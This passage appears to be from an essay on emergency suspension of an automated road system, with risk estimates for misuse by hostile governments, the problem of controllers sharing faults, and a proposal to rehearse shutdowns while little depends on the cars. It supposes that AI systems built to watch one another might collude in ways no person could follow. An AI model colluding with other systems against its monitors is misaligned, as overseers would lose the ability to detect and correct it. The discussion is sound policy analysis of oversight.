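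If suspension is easy, hostile governments could use it too. If each government also had a 1 per cent chance a year of falling to people who wanted to stop the system for bad reasons, the chance that at least two did would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. A month's suspension of the road system would cause 90,000 deaths, so the risk averages about 90 deaths a year. That seems a small risk to accept for a working exit, though the threat of suspension would also be a powerful means of blackmail.

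These figures depend on the controllers being independent. Five governments that buy the same company's software share that software's faults, and an ideology can spread to all of them at once. Systems built to watch one another might cooperate instead. In his 2024 paper, Goertzel doubts that having several parties helps unless they also have suitable motives. Human officials can collude too, but a conspiracy among thousands of them is hard to keep secret, whereas AI systems might reach an understanding that no person could follow.

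Such arrangements would be much easier to set up before people depended on the system. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. Hardly anyone relied on those taxis for their safety. A month without Waymo's cars would probably still cause no more than a handful of extra serious crashes. Governments could therefore rehearse a shutdown now with very little risk, and learn who has the authority to order one, how long it takes and whether the cars stop when ordered to.
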